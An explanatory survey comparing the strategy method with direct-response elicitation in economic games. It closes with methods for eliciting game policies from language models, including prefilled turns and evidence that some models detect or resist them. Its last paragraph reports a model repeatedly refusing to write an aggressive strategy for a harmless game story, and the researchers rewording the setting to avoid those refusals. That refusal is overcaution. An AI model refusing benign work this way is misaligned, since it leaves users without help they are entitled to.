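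Among offers that proposers actually made, laboratory responders accepted more often under the strategy method. Chen and Schonger consider this comparison misleading because proposers offered slightly less under direct response. A simpler check, which avoids both problems, looks only at offers of 40 cents. Every responder who received that offer under direct response accepted it, while significantly fewer accepted it under the strategy method. This supports the direction of their result for that offer, but not the figures of 18 and 27 points.

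Their third experiment had 585 participants in Hamburg, who played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of three. Each player had 100 points and could put 20 into a common project. Everyone then received 0.6 points for each point in the project, so contributing left a player 8 points worse off and each of the others 12 points better off. Afterwards, players could deduct up to 21 points from each other, giving up one point of their own for each point deducted. With neutral wording, people who filled in sheets planned to deduct about 1.1 points more on average than people deducted under direct response. Falk and his colleagues found the reverse in a very similar game.

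Results from trust games are mixed. Chen and Schonger ran an online game with 94 people in which the experimenter tripled whatever the first mover sent. Second movers returned $1.85 for each dollar sent under direct response and $0.66 under the strategy method, so sending money made a profit under direct response but a loss under the strategy method, as in Casari and Cason's study. But when Solnick compared the methods using written messages, second movers returned 29.6% under direct response and 30.8% under the strategy method.

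The two methods give more similar results for cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Brandts and Charness (2000) found no difference in that game or in the related game of Chicken. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found none in a five-player version, although they used the same people for both methods.

### Why the punishment results conflict

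Refusing an ultimatum offer is a form of punishment, since the responder gives up money to deprive the proposer of more. The survey's studies found more punishment under direct response and Chen and Schonger found less, so at least one set of results must depend on something besides the method. Anger at a real insult could explain the survey's result and a sense of duty could explain Chen and Schonger's, but that doesn't explain why the stronger motive would differ between laboratories.

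One possible explanation is how the answer sheet poses the question. In Blount and Bazerman's $10 game, the average cut-off was $4.00 when people named a minimum and $2.33 when they chose offer by offer. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) applies the same distinction, between options seen together and options seen alone, to judgments and decisions in general.

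Asking responders for the minimum offer they would accept could explain part of the 20-point gap in Chen and Schonger's meta-analysis of earlier ultimatum games. Of the 16 strategy-method games they found, 12 asked for a minimum, so an effect of that question could be mistaken for an effect of planning in advance. Only six of the 16 reported acceptance rates. When Chen and Schonger gave larger studies more weight, the gap fell to about 10 points.

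The wording of the question mattered much less in their own laboratory experiment. People who named a minimum accepted 4.3 percentage points fewer of the eleven offers than people who answered offer by offer. That amounts to a cut-off about 5 cents higher on a stake of one euro, whereas Blount and Bazerman's averages differ by 17% of the stake. The online experiment, which found a gap of 20 points, also asked about each offer separately. So the form of the question can distort a comparison, but it can't explain the whole conflict.

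A more promising explanation is that the direction of the difference depends on how bad the offer is. In Oxoby and McLeish's ultimatum game, overall acceptance rates were close (77% under direct response and 82% under the strategy method), but rates for low offers differed widely. Nobody accepted an offer of 1 or 2 out of 10 under direct response, while 37% and 39% said they would under the strategy method. For an offer of 3, the figures were just over 10% and 50%. Few proposers make such low offers, so the direct-response figures probably come from a handful of people.

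Chen and Schonger's laboratory data fit this surprisingly well. Responders under direct response were more than twice as sensitive to the size of the offer as those who filled in sheets. With the neutral wording, the fitted lines for the two groups cross at an offer of about 30 cents. Above that, people accepted more often under direct response, and below it they refused more often. On this reading, someone who faces a real offer of 40 cents takes the money, someone who faces a real offer of 10 cents is insulted and refuses it, and people filling in sheets react less to the difference.

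The online experiment showed the opposite pattern. Responders with sheets were more sensitive, and the gap was widest for low offers. The meta-analysis found a similar tendency. Because this explanation fits one of Chen and Schonger's ultimatum experiments but contradicts the other, it needs a new test with enough low offers under direct response.

The price of punishment may also matter. In Brosig and colleagues' cheap version, a responder could give up 2 marks to take 14 from the first mover. In Chen and Schonger's dilemma, each deduction cost the punisher as much as it cost the target, so it couldn't narrow the gap between them. If anger leads people to punish mostly when they can do a lot of damage for little money, direct response should raise punishment more in the first game than in the second. That would explain a smaller effect in the Hamburg experiment, but not a reversed one.

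### A much larger sample

Several of these disagreements involve groups of twenty to forty people, where large gaps in either direction can appear by chance. Chen and Roel (2019), in *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, have since tested two simple games in a much larger experiment, and they registered its design before collecting the data. (This is Zhuoqiong Chen, not the Daniel Chen who worked with Schonger.) They planned for 500 people in each strategy-method group and 1,500 in each direct-response group. The direct-response groups were to be larger because each second mover in them would reveal her answer to only one move.

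Chen and Roel used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player moved after the first, and an ultimatum game with only an equal and an unequal offer. They also varied what participants expected, by telling them about earlier experiments in which most first movers had been selfish or most had not. They suspected that people find it hard to think about one hypothetical move at a time, so someone who expects selfishness might give selfish answers for every possible move, even a generous one.

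In the final experiment of *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), which had more than 8,000 participants, the strategy method did not appear to change how likely second movers were to reward cooperation or refuse unfair offers. It did make them less likely to reward defection or refuse fair offers, which the paper interprets as a reduction in mistakes.

That interpretation is convincing for the refusals. Someone who turns down an equal split loses money and punishes a person who has treated her well, so a misunderstanding or a careless click is a likely cause. Showing both offers on one sheet makes the difference between them hard to miss. The interpretation is less certain for rewarding defection, because some people may cooperate whatever the other player does. Seeing the two cases together might lead such a person to treat them differently, but she would be changing her mind rather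 than correcting an error.

This result should carry more weight than the small ultimatum experiments on either side. It casts doubt on the idea that the strategy method generally makes people either harsher or milder. Both this study and Chen and Schonger's first experiment used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the type of participant doesn't obviously explain why they differ. But the large study used neutral wording and gave each player only two options, so effects could still be bigger where people have many options or stronger feelings, or where punishment is especially cheap.

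### Deciding when to stop

In the *centipede game*, two players take turns. On each turn, a player can either pass or take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game. Passing makes both piles bigger but gives the other player the next chance to take. One version that Hu and colleagues used has six turns. Player 1 can take 1 unit at the first turn and leave player 2 with nothing, and each pass adds half a unit to both piles.

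At the last turn, player 2 gets 3.5 by taking and 3 by passing, so she should take. That would leave player 1 with 2.5, so he should take 3 at the fifth turn instead. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so player 1 should take at the first turn. Player 1 then gets 1 and player 2 gets 0, whereas they would get 4 and 3 if both always passed. Experiments since 1992 have found that people's behaviour differs greatly from this prediction.

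*Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games* (García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík, 2020) compared the two methods in four such games. Behaviour differed significantly in two of them, with people stopping earlier under direct response. Anger is not an obvious explanation, because no one has done anything offensive before the first player decides.

Hu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the shortened list of plans in the reduced strategy method. Shortening the list can change what players expect from an opponent who chooses at random, as in Battigalli's example. Here the short list has four plans: stop at the first, second or third turn, or never stop. An opponent who picks at random from this list stops at the first turn a quarter of the time, while one who tosses a coin at each turn stops there half the time. A player therefore does better to keep passing for longer against the first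 opponent.

To test this, they had the same people play six centipede games under direct response, with the short list, and with a separate decision for every turn. People stopped later with the short list in all six games. In five of the six, direct response and separate decisions for every turn did not differ significantly. So most of the gap seems to come from using the short list rather than from asking people to decide in advance.

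Direct response doesn't make people stop earlier in every game of this kind. Murphy, Rapoport and Parco studied a three-player game in which the payoff grew for up to 45 seconds and each player wanted to be the one who ended it. Late in the session, players cooperated more under direct response than under the strategy method. This is one of the four clear differences in the survey, but the data for the two methods come from separate studies, and the groups had played different numbers of rounds.

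### What carries over from one method to the other

Rates of punishment and the amounts people return can differ by a factor of two or more between the methods, in either direction. An experimenter who needs to know how often something happens therefore can't safely apply one method's figure to the other. The effects of changing a game are more dependable. Brandts and Charness found no case in which a treatment effect appeared with the strategy method but was missing under direct response. One such treatment effect is the extra punishment for deception in their 2003 experiment.

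A treatment effect can also appear under direct response but not under the strategy method. In the ultimatum games of Güth and his colleagues, responders who faced an unfair offer seemed to care whether the proposer could have chosen an exactly equal split instead of a nearly equal one. This effect was marginal under direct response and absent under the strategy method. Brandts and Charness therefore suggest that the strategy method gives a lower bound on treatment effects. An effect that appears under it would probably appear under direct response too, but an effect that doesn't appear may still exist.

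Chen and Schonger challenge this with experiments that changed the wording. In the laboratory ultimatum game, using the words "dictator" and "subject" raised acceptance by about 7 points under direct response and lowered it by about 2 under the strategy method. The effect also changed sign in the Hamburg dilemma, where they replaced "group" with "team" and a purple background with a red one. Among people who deducted anything, this raised the average deduction by about 3 points under direct response and lowered it by about 2 under the strategy method. But Chen and Schonger describe these effects as weak within each method, and mainly the difference between the methods is statistically significant. The experiments give reason not to rely on the lower bound, but they are not a clear case of an effect that appears under the strategy method and vanishes under direct response.

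Publication bias could have skewed the published results in both directions. Brandts and Charness point out that a study designed to compare the two methods may be easier to publish if it finds a difference, while one that includes the comparison as a robustness check may be easier to publish if it finds none.

Seale and Rapoport asked players to decide whether to enter a market with limited room and compared their strategies with behaviour in two earlier direct-response studies. Only one of 30 tests showed a difference in the average number of entrants. But the methods led to different conclusions about individual players, particularly about whether each had a clear cut-off for entering.

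## Whether people follow the strategies they state

A comparison between groups can't show whether any one person is consistent. Suppose half the people in one group write that they would accept an offer of 3, and half the people in another group accept that offer when they receive it. The figures would be the same whether everyone would do what they wrote or everyone would do the opposite.

Average refusal rates give only a range for how many people would answer differently under the two methods. In the ultimatum games of Güth and his colleagues, the rates were 44% and 30%. If both figures were exact for a single population, between 14% and 74% of people would answer differently.

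To measure how often people follow their stated strategies, an experimenter has to collect a plan and a choice from the same person. But people remember what they wrote, and may stick to it to save effort or to seem consistent. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because people sometimes answer differently when they face the same question twice. Brandts and Charness mention an estimate by Harless and Camerer that this happens 15 to 25% of the time.

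### Choosing afresh after writing a plan

Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, had students in Tilburg play a game in which people stand in a line and each moves once. A player chooses A, the cooperative option, or B, and her payoff depends on both her choice and the next player's. She earns 50 guilders if both choose A and 30 if both choose B. If she chooses A and the next player chooses B, she earns 15. If she chooses B and the next player chooses A, she earns 70. B therefore pays more unless her choice influences the next player's. After each move, there was a 90% chance that the line continued.

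Each player wrote a full strategy, and most then took a turn in the game, knowing what earlier players had done. A die roll decided whether the strategies or the actual choices would count for money. Three of the 31 choices differed from the player's own strategy. This was an easy test of consistency, because 33 of the 39 strategies were "always A" or "always B".

In another treatment, the instructions recommended a harsher conditional strategy: choose A if every earlier player has chosen A, and otherwise choose B. Here 8 of 30 choices departed from the player's strategy. With groups this small, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the rates alone are weak evidence. Only eight people had adopted the recommended strategy, and five of them departed from it, all by choosing A when it required B. Offerman and his co-authors suggest that people realised how grim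 the strategy was only when they had to act on it.

These few departures had a large effect on cooperation. People whose strategies required B made 5 of the 11 cooperative choices in that treatment. When Offerman and colleagues simulated lines of players who followed the written strategies exactly, cooperation started at 37% and quickly fell to 7%, because a single B led every player with a grim strategy further down the line to choose B. The real players cooperated 37% of the time overall. Each treatment had only four real lines, so luck in the order of players may explain some of the gap. In the treatment without a recommendation, the simulated and real rates were close, at about 18% and 16%.

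Sonnemans found closer agreement in a task that involved no other people. Subjects sold an article to a computer. They could pay for more bids, or stop at any time and take the highest bid so far. As *Decisions and strategies in a sequential search experiment* (1998) describes, they practised extensively and then played 20 periods for money. In each period they first made their decisions by hand, and then their written strategy ran on the same bids. A random draw determined whether they were paid for their own decisions or for the strategy's result. According to Brandts and Charness, the decisions matched the strategy in 91.8% of cases. Twenty of the 31 subjects never changed their strategy, and seven more changed only the numbers in it.

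Evidence that people follow their stated strategies is more impressive when the bids are close to their cutoffs. Someone who plans to sell at 80 or above can easily follow her plan if the bids are 20 and 95, so a bid of 78 is a much better test.

Fischbacher and Gächter used a public-goods game with groups of four. Subjects filled in a table with 21 rows, stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others. They also made ordinary contribution decisions for ten periods, and the order of the two methods varied. Most people's decisions were consistent with their tables to within two tokens in at least seven of the ten periods. If contributions could range from 0 to 20 tokens, as the 21 rows suggest, a random contribution would come that close less than a quarter of the time. The agreement held for people with quite different kinds of plan, not only for free riders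 who wrote zero in every row and then contributed nothing.

Stated strategies can also be more consistent than actual choices. Rapoport and Fuller had buyers and sellers bid against each other for 25 rounds and then list a bid for each of 25 possible values of the item. The lists were clearly related to the earlier bids, but reversals, such as a buyer bidding less for an item that was worth more to her, were less common in the lists. Such a slip is easier to notice in an ordered list than when the values come up at random over 25 rounds.

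### When the plan stands unless someone changes it

Other experimenters showed people the situation that had come up and let them revise their earlier answer. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre asked 63 people whether they would insure their experimental earnings at each of seven possible levels of wealth. After learning their actual level, only two changed their choice. Brandts and Charness point out that people might simply dislike changing their minds.

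In a trust game run by Fong and her colleagues, a first mover could keep a coupon or pass it to a responder, for whom it was worth 6 units. The responder could then send back up to 4 units, each of which was doubled. Responders wrote a plan for three cases: the first mover kept the coupon, passed one that would have been worth nothing to him, or passed one that would have been worth 4 units to him. After learning which case applied, they could pay 4% of their endowment to revise their answer. Twelve of the 80 responders did so, six to return more and six to return less.

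Fong and her colleagues conclude that the strategy method did not bias choices systematically, and they regard a 15% revision rate as ordinary error. The even split supports their conclusion about bias, but it also means that a group comparison would have missed these changes. The error explanation is less complete, because a person who pays to change her answer has probably thought about the change, even if the original answer was careless. The fee would also have stopped anyone who only slightly preferred a different answer.

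In *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?* (Armantier, 2006), participants played an ultimatum game after receiving large, unequal endowments. Responders stated the lowest offer they would accept, saw the actual offer, and could then revise their answer. A revision had only a 50% chance of taking effect, which gave responders a reason to take their original answer seriously. Brandts and Charness report that responders revised 5.9% of the time over 60 rounds.

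About half of the revisions came in the first ten rounds. Revisions made up roughly 18% of decisions in those rounds and 3% in the rest, so someone who sampled only the later rounds would have concluded that people almost never depart from their plans. Revisions were by far the most common when the offer fell just below the stated minimum, presumably because responders found that they would rather have the money. Many offers were nowhere near that minimum, so the overall rate understates how often people changed their minds when the decision was close.

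| Experiment | How people made the actual choice | Departures from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre | Could revise the plan | 2 of 63 people |
| Armantier | Could revise, with a 50% chance of success | 5.9% of decisions |
| Fong and colleagues | Could revise for a fee | 12 of 80 people |
| Sonnemans | Chose separately | 8.2% of cases |
| Offerman and colleagues, no recommendation | Chose separately | 3 of 31 choices |
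| Offerman and colleagues, with recommendation | Chose separately | 8 of 30 choices |

The two lowest rates come from experiments in which the plan stood unless the person changed it. Reluctance to revise may have inflated agreement between plans and choices in these experiments, but the games differ in too many other ways to tell. A direct test would use one game and randomly assign people either to revise their earlier answer or to choose again without seeing it. Brandts and Charness add that the chance to revise can also distort the plan itself, because people may take less care over an answer they can change later.

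### Plans for repeated games

A plan for a repeated game has to cover whatever the other player does over many rounds, so people need some experience before they can write a sensible one. The experiment in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) gave participants that experience.

Subjects first spent 20 minutes playing ordinary matches, each against a randomly chosen partner. They then wrote a memory-1 plan by answering five questions, one for each situation the plan covers. For the next 20 minutes, they still made every choice themselves. After each match, the screen showed what both players had done and what the subject's plan would have done, and the subject could rewrite the plan. When time ran out, even mid-match, the plans became binding and played about 15 matches without further input.

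Since the plan would eventually be used to play for money, people had a good reason to write one they were happy with. In this respect the procedure is close to Selten's original method. However, a subject who sees a mismatch between her plan and her behaviour can remove it by changing either one, which weakens the procedure as a test of consistency.

Writing a plan seems to have had little effect on how people played. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared their subjects with those in an earlier experiment of theirs that had not asked for plans. Across six measures of cooperation in each of four treatments, 2 of the 24 differences were significant at the 10% level, about what chance would produce.

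Three strategies, *tit for tat*, *grim* and *always defect*, accounted for most of the plans. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim* cooperates until either player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. The table gives the share of subjects whose last plan before the binding phase exactly matched one of these strategies.

| Chance of another round | Points each for mutual cooperation | Tit for tat | Grim | Always defect |
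|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 6% | 6% | 58% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 13% | 36% | 32% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 11% | 5% | 41% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 33% | 39% | 9% |
| 9/10 | 32 | 42% | 12% | 14% |

People chose plans that made sense given the incentives. Mutual defection paid each player 25 points, and a lone defector got 50. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation and d the chance of another round. Against a Grim opponent, cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − d) on average, while defecting throughout is worth 50 + 25d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ 50 − 25d. With d = 1/2 the threshold is 37.5, so a reward of 32 is too low, and most people in that treatment chose to defect always. With d = 3/4 the threshold is 31.25, so a reward of 32 is only just enough, and few people took the risk of cooperating.

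Some of the remaining plans allowed for cooperation but would always lead to defection. In the treatment in the top row, another 10% of subjects planned to defect in the first round and then cooperate only if both players had just cooperated. Because a player with this plan starts by defecting, the condition is never met and the player defects in every round. However many rounds we observed, we couldn't distinguish these subjects from those who wrote "defect" five times.

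### Inferring the plan from play

Researchers usually have only the record of play, and they often use a *finite mixture model* to infer strategies from it. They start with a list of candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them, with occasional mistakes. If a person made n choices and a strategy fits m of them, the probability of her record under that strategy is β^m × (1 − β)^(n − m), where β is the chance that she follows her strategy correctly on any one choice. The researchers then look for the value of β and the share of people following each strategy that together make the full set of records most probable.

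Dal Bó and Fréchette checked this method against the plans. One comparison used a restricted sample, so its shares differ somewhat from those above. The method worked well for the longest matches. It estimated that 50% of people played tit for tat, the same share as in the plans, and that 23% always defected, against 18% in the plans. It was less accurate with a 3/4 chance of another round and a reward of 48. There it estimated that 13% played tit for tat, against 36% in the plans, and that 56% played Grim, against 41% in the plans.

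Tit for tat and Grim are easily confused because, as memory-1 plans, they have the same answers to four of the five questions. They differ only after a round in which the player herself defected and the other player cooperated. That situation rarely occurs when most pairs cooperate throughout, and in those pairs even someone who would cooperate unconditionally leaves the same record.

### One dataset, two readings

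The problem gets worse if people might be randomising. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) describes two analyses of the same treatment from an experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55% of the subjects played tit for tat. Breitmoser estimated that 90% played a single type of randomised strategy called *Semi-Grim*. A Semi-Grim player cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round and defects if both defected. If only one cooperated, the Semi-Grim player cooperates with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on which one it was.

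Both readings are possible because the strategies agree in the situations that come up most. A player might cooperate for ten rounds, see the other player defect, and then defect along with him for ten more. Tit for tat and Grim fit all of her choices. A Semi-Grim strategy with a 30% chance of cooperating after a one-sided defection fits almost as well, since it gives her first defection a 70% probability and matches all her other choices.

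Romero and Rosokha tried to settle the matter by asking people for their probabilities of cooperating. They adapted the same procedure. Subjects played ten games normally, ten with a plan they could override, and then two sets of 20 games with a binding plan. For each of the five situations, subjects could set any whole-number chance of cooperating from 0 to 100%.

By the last 20 games, 83 of the 124 subjects had a plan that included some randomness. Of the 39 subjects with fully deterministic plans, 37 had chosen tit for tat, Grim or always defect. Nobody had written a Semi-Grim plan, and only ten people had a plan close to it even when Romero and Rosokha allowed each probability to be off by as much as 25 percentage points. Subjects who randomised after a one-sided defection tended to be more willing to cooperate if they had been the defector than if they had been the victim, as in a noisy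 version of tit for tat.

They then ignored the plans and applied the statistical methods to the moves alone. Using Breitmoser's list of strategies, they estimated that 35% of subjects played Semi-Grim, the strategy nobody had written. About 80% of the choices followed mutual cooperation or mutual defection, where Semi-Grim makes the same prediction as tit for tat and Grim. Its adjustable probability could then be fitted to the remaining 20%. With a list of only deterministic strategies, the method got the main three broadly right but counted many people with noisy versions of tit for tat as playing the exact strategy. The errors under both lists made the list's own assumptions look better than they were.

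The written plans are an imperfect standard too. On the slider that subjects used, 99 of the 101 positions meant randomising, so a person who wanted to defect but stopped at 2% counted as having a mixed strategy. In later sessions, Romero and Rosokha first asked people whether they wanted to randomise, and let them use rules that looked back as far as eight rounds. The share of people whose plans included some randomness fell to between 50 and 60%. People were also still learning. Between the two binding phases of the main experiment, 48 subjects made their plans less random and 24 made them more random.

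Another result suggests that plans can be harsher than play. After a round in which they had cooperated and the other player had defected, subjects cooperated again 35% of the time when choosing each move themselves, 27% when they had a plan they could override, and 17% and then 12% in the two binding phases. Similarly, some people in Offerman's experiment wrote down a grim strategy and then relented. But the binding phases came last, so practice could explain some of the decline in cooperation. Romero and Rosokha also suggest that writing a plan makes people deliberate more, and that a rule affects earnings over many rounds, whereas a single choice directly affects only one. Subjects rarely overrode their plans when they could, but the screen showed them the planned move each time and warned them if they departed from it, so this is weak evidence that they would have followed the plans without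 those prompts.

A deterministic strategy can also look random if it depends on more rounds than the observer records. One subject in the later sessions always defected, except that she cooperated for a round if she had defected and the other player had cooperated twice in a row. An observer who recorded only the previous round would see her cooperate 31% of the time after a round in which she defected and the other player cooperated, and would think she was choosing at random.

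More data of the same kind won't show which strategy a player follows if the situations that distinguish the strategies stay rare. For example, observers can tell tit for tat from Grim only if the other player defects once and then goes back to cooperating. Both strategies answer the defection with a defection, but in the following round tit for tat cooperates again and Grim does not.

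## Ways to obtain a policy from a language model

An evaluator can ask a language model about every situation in a game, however rare, without letting any answer influence the others. No experimenter can do this with a person. The evaluator can also ask for the whole policy at once. The form of the request limits which policies the model can express and can change its answers.

A ten-round prisoner's dilemma can illustrate five formats, each with a prompt that begins with the same rules. In each round, two players choose J or F at the same time. If both choose J, each gets 3 points, and if both choose F, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the player who chose F gets 5 and the other gets 0. J is the cooperative choice, but the prompt avoids the words "cooperate" and "defect" because they might suggest that one choice is right.

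### A full table in one answer

After the rules, the evaluator lists the situations:

> For each situation, give the percentage chance that you choose J: (1) in the first round; (2) after you both chose J; (3) after you chose J and the other player chose F; (4) after you chose F and the other player chose J; (5) after you both chose F.

The model returns five numbers that define a memory-1 strategy. Tit for tat is 100, 100, 0, 100, 0, and Grim is 100, 100, 0, 0, 0. This format cannot represent a player who forgives one defection but not two, or one who cooperates until the last round and then defects. Leaving out last-round defection matters when players know the game ends after round ten, because nobody can punish a defection in that round.

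A longer memory fixes this but makes the table grow quickly. A policy that conditions on the last m rounds needs 1 + 4 + … + 4^m = (4^(m+1) − 1)/3 entries. The terms before 4^m cover the early rounds, when fewer than m rounds have been played.

| Rounds the policy looks back | Situations | Policies without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 |
| 2 | 21 | 2,097,152 |
| 3 | 85 | about 4 × 10^25 |
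| 9 (the full history) | 349,525 | a number with 105,218 digits |

A player who never randomises and always follows her plan needs far fewer entries, because only the other player's moves can vary. That leaves 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. The other 348,502 arise only if she departs from her plan. Leaving them out gives something like the reduced strategy method that Hu and colleagues describe, but 1,023 entries is still a lot for one answer.

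If an agent runs 50 commands during a task and each can have ten different results, there are 10^50 possible sequences of results. Any policy that a model states for a long task therefore has to group situations into broad classes and give a rule for each, such as "ask before deleting anything important". The agent still has to decide each time which class it is in.

### A threshold

A single number can stand for a whole policy if the situations have a natural order:

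> You will choose J until the other player has chosen F a certain number of times, and then choose F for the rest of the match. What number do you pick? Answer from 0 to 9, or "never".

The answer selects one of eleven policies. An answer of 0 means always defecting, 1 gives the same play as Grim, and "never" means always cooperating. The model can't contradict itself, but it also can't choose tit for tat, because none of these policies returns to cooperating after defecting, as tit for tat does.

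Thresholds suit the ultimatum game better, although some of Mitzkewitz and Nagel's responders had good reasons not to use one. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models for the smallest share of $100 they would accept. GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 trials. That answer determines GPT-4o's response to every possible offer only if the model would also accept any larger amount.

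The answer format can also affect the number a model gives. Wang and colleagues compared open answers with a menu of 21 options in five decisions, including this one. The menu significantly changed the answers in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision.

### One situation per conversation

For node-by-node questioning, each prompt describes a single situation:

> In the last round, you chose J and the other player chose F. Which letter do you choose now?

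The model answers each question with one letter. Asking each question 100 times takes 500 short conversations for a memory-1 strategy, 2,100 for a memory-2 strategy and about 35 million for the full history. Any box can then hold any probability, estimated from how often the model gives each letter.

However, these frequencies measure something different from the percentages in a table. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise, and started each decision in a fresh conversation. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, whereas following the instruction would have produced about 166.

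A model without a source of randomness could write in a table that it intends to cooperate 70% of the time, then cooperate in all 100 fresh conversations. When Foster gave the models a random-number tool, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

Frequencies can also suggest randomness where there is none. In one of Foster's games, the payoffs gave the model no reason to prefer either action, and Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half the prompts, so the overall split was exactly even and could be mistaken for random choice. The letters used as labels also affected choices. When Qwen3.8 answered without reasoning, it chose an action 29 percentage points less often when the action was labeled J than when it was labeled F. An evaluator who used my letters without also swapping them could mistake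 a preference for the letter F for a tendency to defect.

Separate conversations also remove any connection between a model's answers. For example, a model might settle on "always J" or "always F" at the start of each conversation, with equal chances. Its table would contain five 100s or five 0s, but node-by-node questioning would give 50% in every box. A player who followed that assembled policy would choose J in all ten rounds in only one of 1,024 matches, while the model itself would do so in half of them if it stuck to its plan.

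### Asking together, in sequence or apart

An intermediate method is to ask the questions one at a time in the same conversation. *QSTN* (2025), which describes software for giving questionnaires to models, calls this *sequential* presentation. It calls putting all the questions in a single message a *battery*, and asking each question in a new context *single-item* presentation.

Wang and colleagues compared the first two of these using sets of 25 decisions. In each decision, a model divided 100 points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, or between itself and another player. The exchange rates changed from one decision to the next. Wang and colleagues scored each set from 0 to 1 by how well a single consistent set of preferences could explain it.

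| Model | Risk, in sequence | Risk, together | Sharing, in sequence | Sharing, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.994 | 0.889 |

The two small models became much less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions at once, while the two larger ones barely changed. Rapoport and Fuller found the opposite with people, whose bids were more orderly in a list. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single reply gives a model less room to reason step by step. The larger models scored so close to 1 that the test couldn't have shown much difference between the formats, and they might still do worse on a table with hundreds of rows.

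Both formats let a model see its earlier answers, so this experiment can't show how much seeing them affects later ones. Foster's results suggest that the effect is large, at least for random choices. In one treatment, models made ten decisions in a row and could see their previous choices. When told to choose each letter with probability one half, Gemma 4 chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences. Independent coin tosses would split evenly in about 12 of 48. The model was filling a quota, which it could do only because it saw its earlier choices.

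*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a precise way to measure this kind of influence. For each of 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about the same thing, the experiment inserts a forced "Yes" or "No" into a conversation as the model's own answer to the first question, then asks the second. The two versions of the conversation differ in a single token, so any difference in the probability of the second answer must come from the first. An evaluator could use this method to check whether the entry for one situation in a policy table shifts the entry for the next.

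Whether such influence is a fault depends on the purpose. *SCBO* (2026) puts related survey questions in the same prompt when a model has to predict how a person would answer them, because a person's answers tend to be correlated. An evaluator who wants the model's overall plan has a similar reason to ask for all of it at once. An evaluator who wants to know how the model would react to a situation that comes up on its own should keep the other answers out of the prompt.

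Gai (2026) plans to run the comparison on people, according to the registration for *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. One group of 100 would see all 25 decisions on one page. Two other groups would see them one at a time, one with their earlier answers displayed and the other with them hidden. The group with hidden answers is as close as an experimenter can get to starting a fresh conversation for each decision, though people will still remember some of what they chose.

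### Moves the model never made

Node-by-node questions about later rounds have to describe a history that the model never played. This causes the most trouble when the history includes a move the model wouldn't make. Suppose a model always starts with J, but the evaluator tells it that it chose F in the first round while the other player chose J. The model might treat its F as a mistake and switch to J to make amends, or infer that it is playing a tough strategy and choose F again. Either response would be reasonable.

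If the question describes only the last round, a third possibility is that the model chose F to punish an earlier defection left out of the question. Tit for tat and Grim differ in exactly this situation, so the entry an evaluator most needs may also be the hardest to interpret.

The evaluator can also write the earlier moves into the conversation as if the model had produced them, instead of describing them in the question. Researchers call this inserted text a *prefill* and use it to set up rare situations.

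*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models could distinguish their own output from inserted or edited text more often than chance. Some models said that someone had tampered with the conversation. Others disowned their earlier turns without being asked about them, or resisted the direction of the inserted text. A model that returns to J after a forged F may therefore be rejecting the forgery, in which case its choice tells us little about how it would behave after its own defection.

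*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tests for the same ability but warns the model first. The prompt tells the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its reply, lists signs to look for, and requires a verdict. This shows what a model can detect when it is looking, but a model in an ordinary evaluation gets no such warning and could be less suspicious.

An evaluator can avoid forging the model's moves by having it play against a scripted partner. But the game then never reaches situations that the model's own choices rule out. To reach those, the software could occasionally replace the model's move with the opposite one and tell the model it has done so. A defection produced this way would be a real event in the game, although the model may respond to it differently than to one it chose.

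### A strategy in prose

The evaluator can also drop the list of situations and ask for a description:

> Describe the strategy you will follow for all ten rounds. Include what you do in the first and last rounds and how you respond to the other player's choices.

A written answer can contain almost any rule. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies for a long prisoner's dilemma often compared its running score with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. A memory-1 table would have missed this difference. The drawback is that somebody has to turn the words into moves and decide, for example, whether "retaliate against persistent defection" means after two defections or after five.

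Willis and colleagues asked both models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three kinds of prompt. The first gave the rules of the game. With the second, the model criticised its first attempt and rewrote it. With the third, the model wrote a strategy for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted it to the game. The researchers collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt, 450 in total. GPT-4o translated them all into Python, and the researchers repaired faulty code by hand when the intended strategy was clear.

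A model may refuse to write a strategy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics who could share or hide their findings. Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering, and refusals were no longer a problem.

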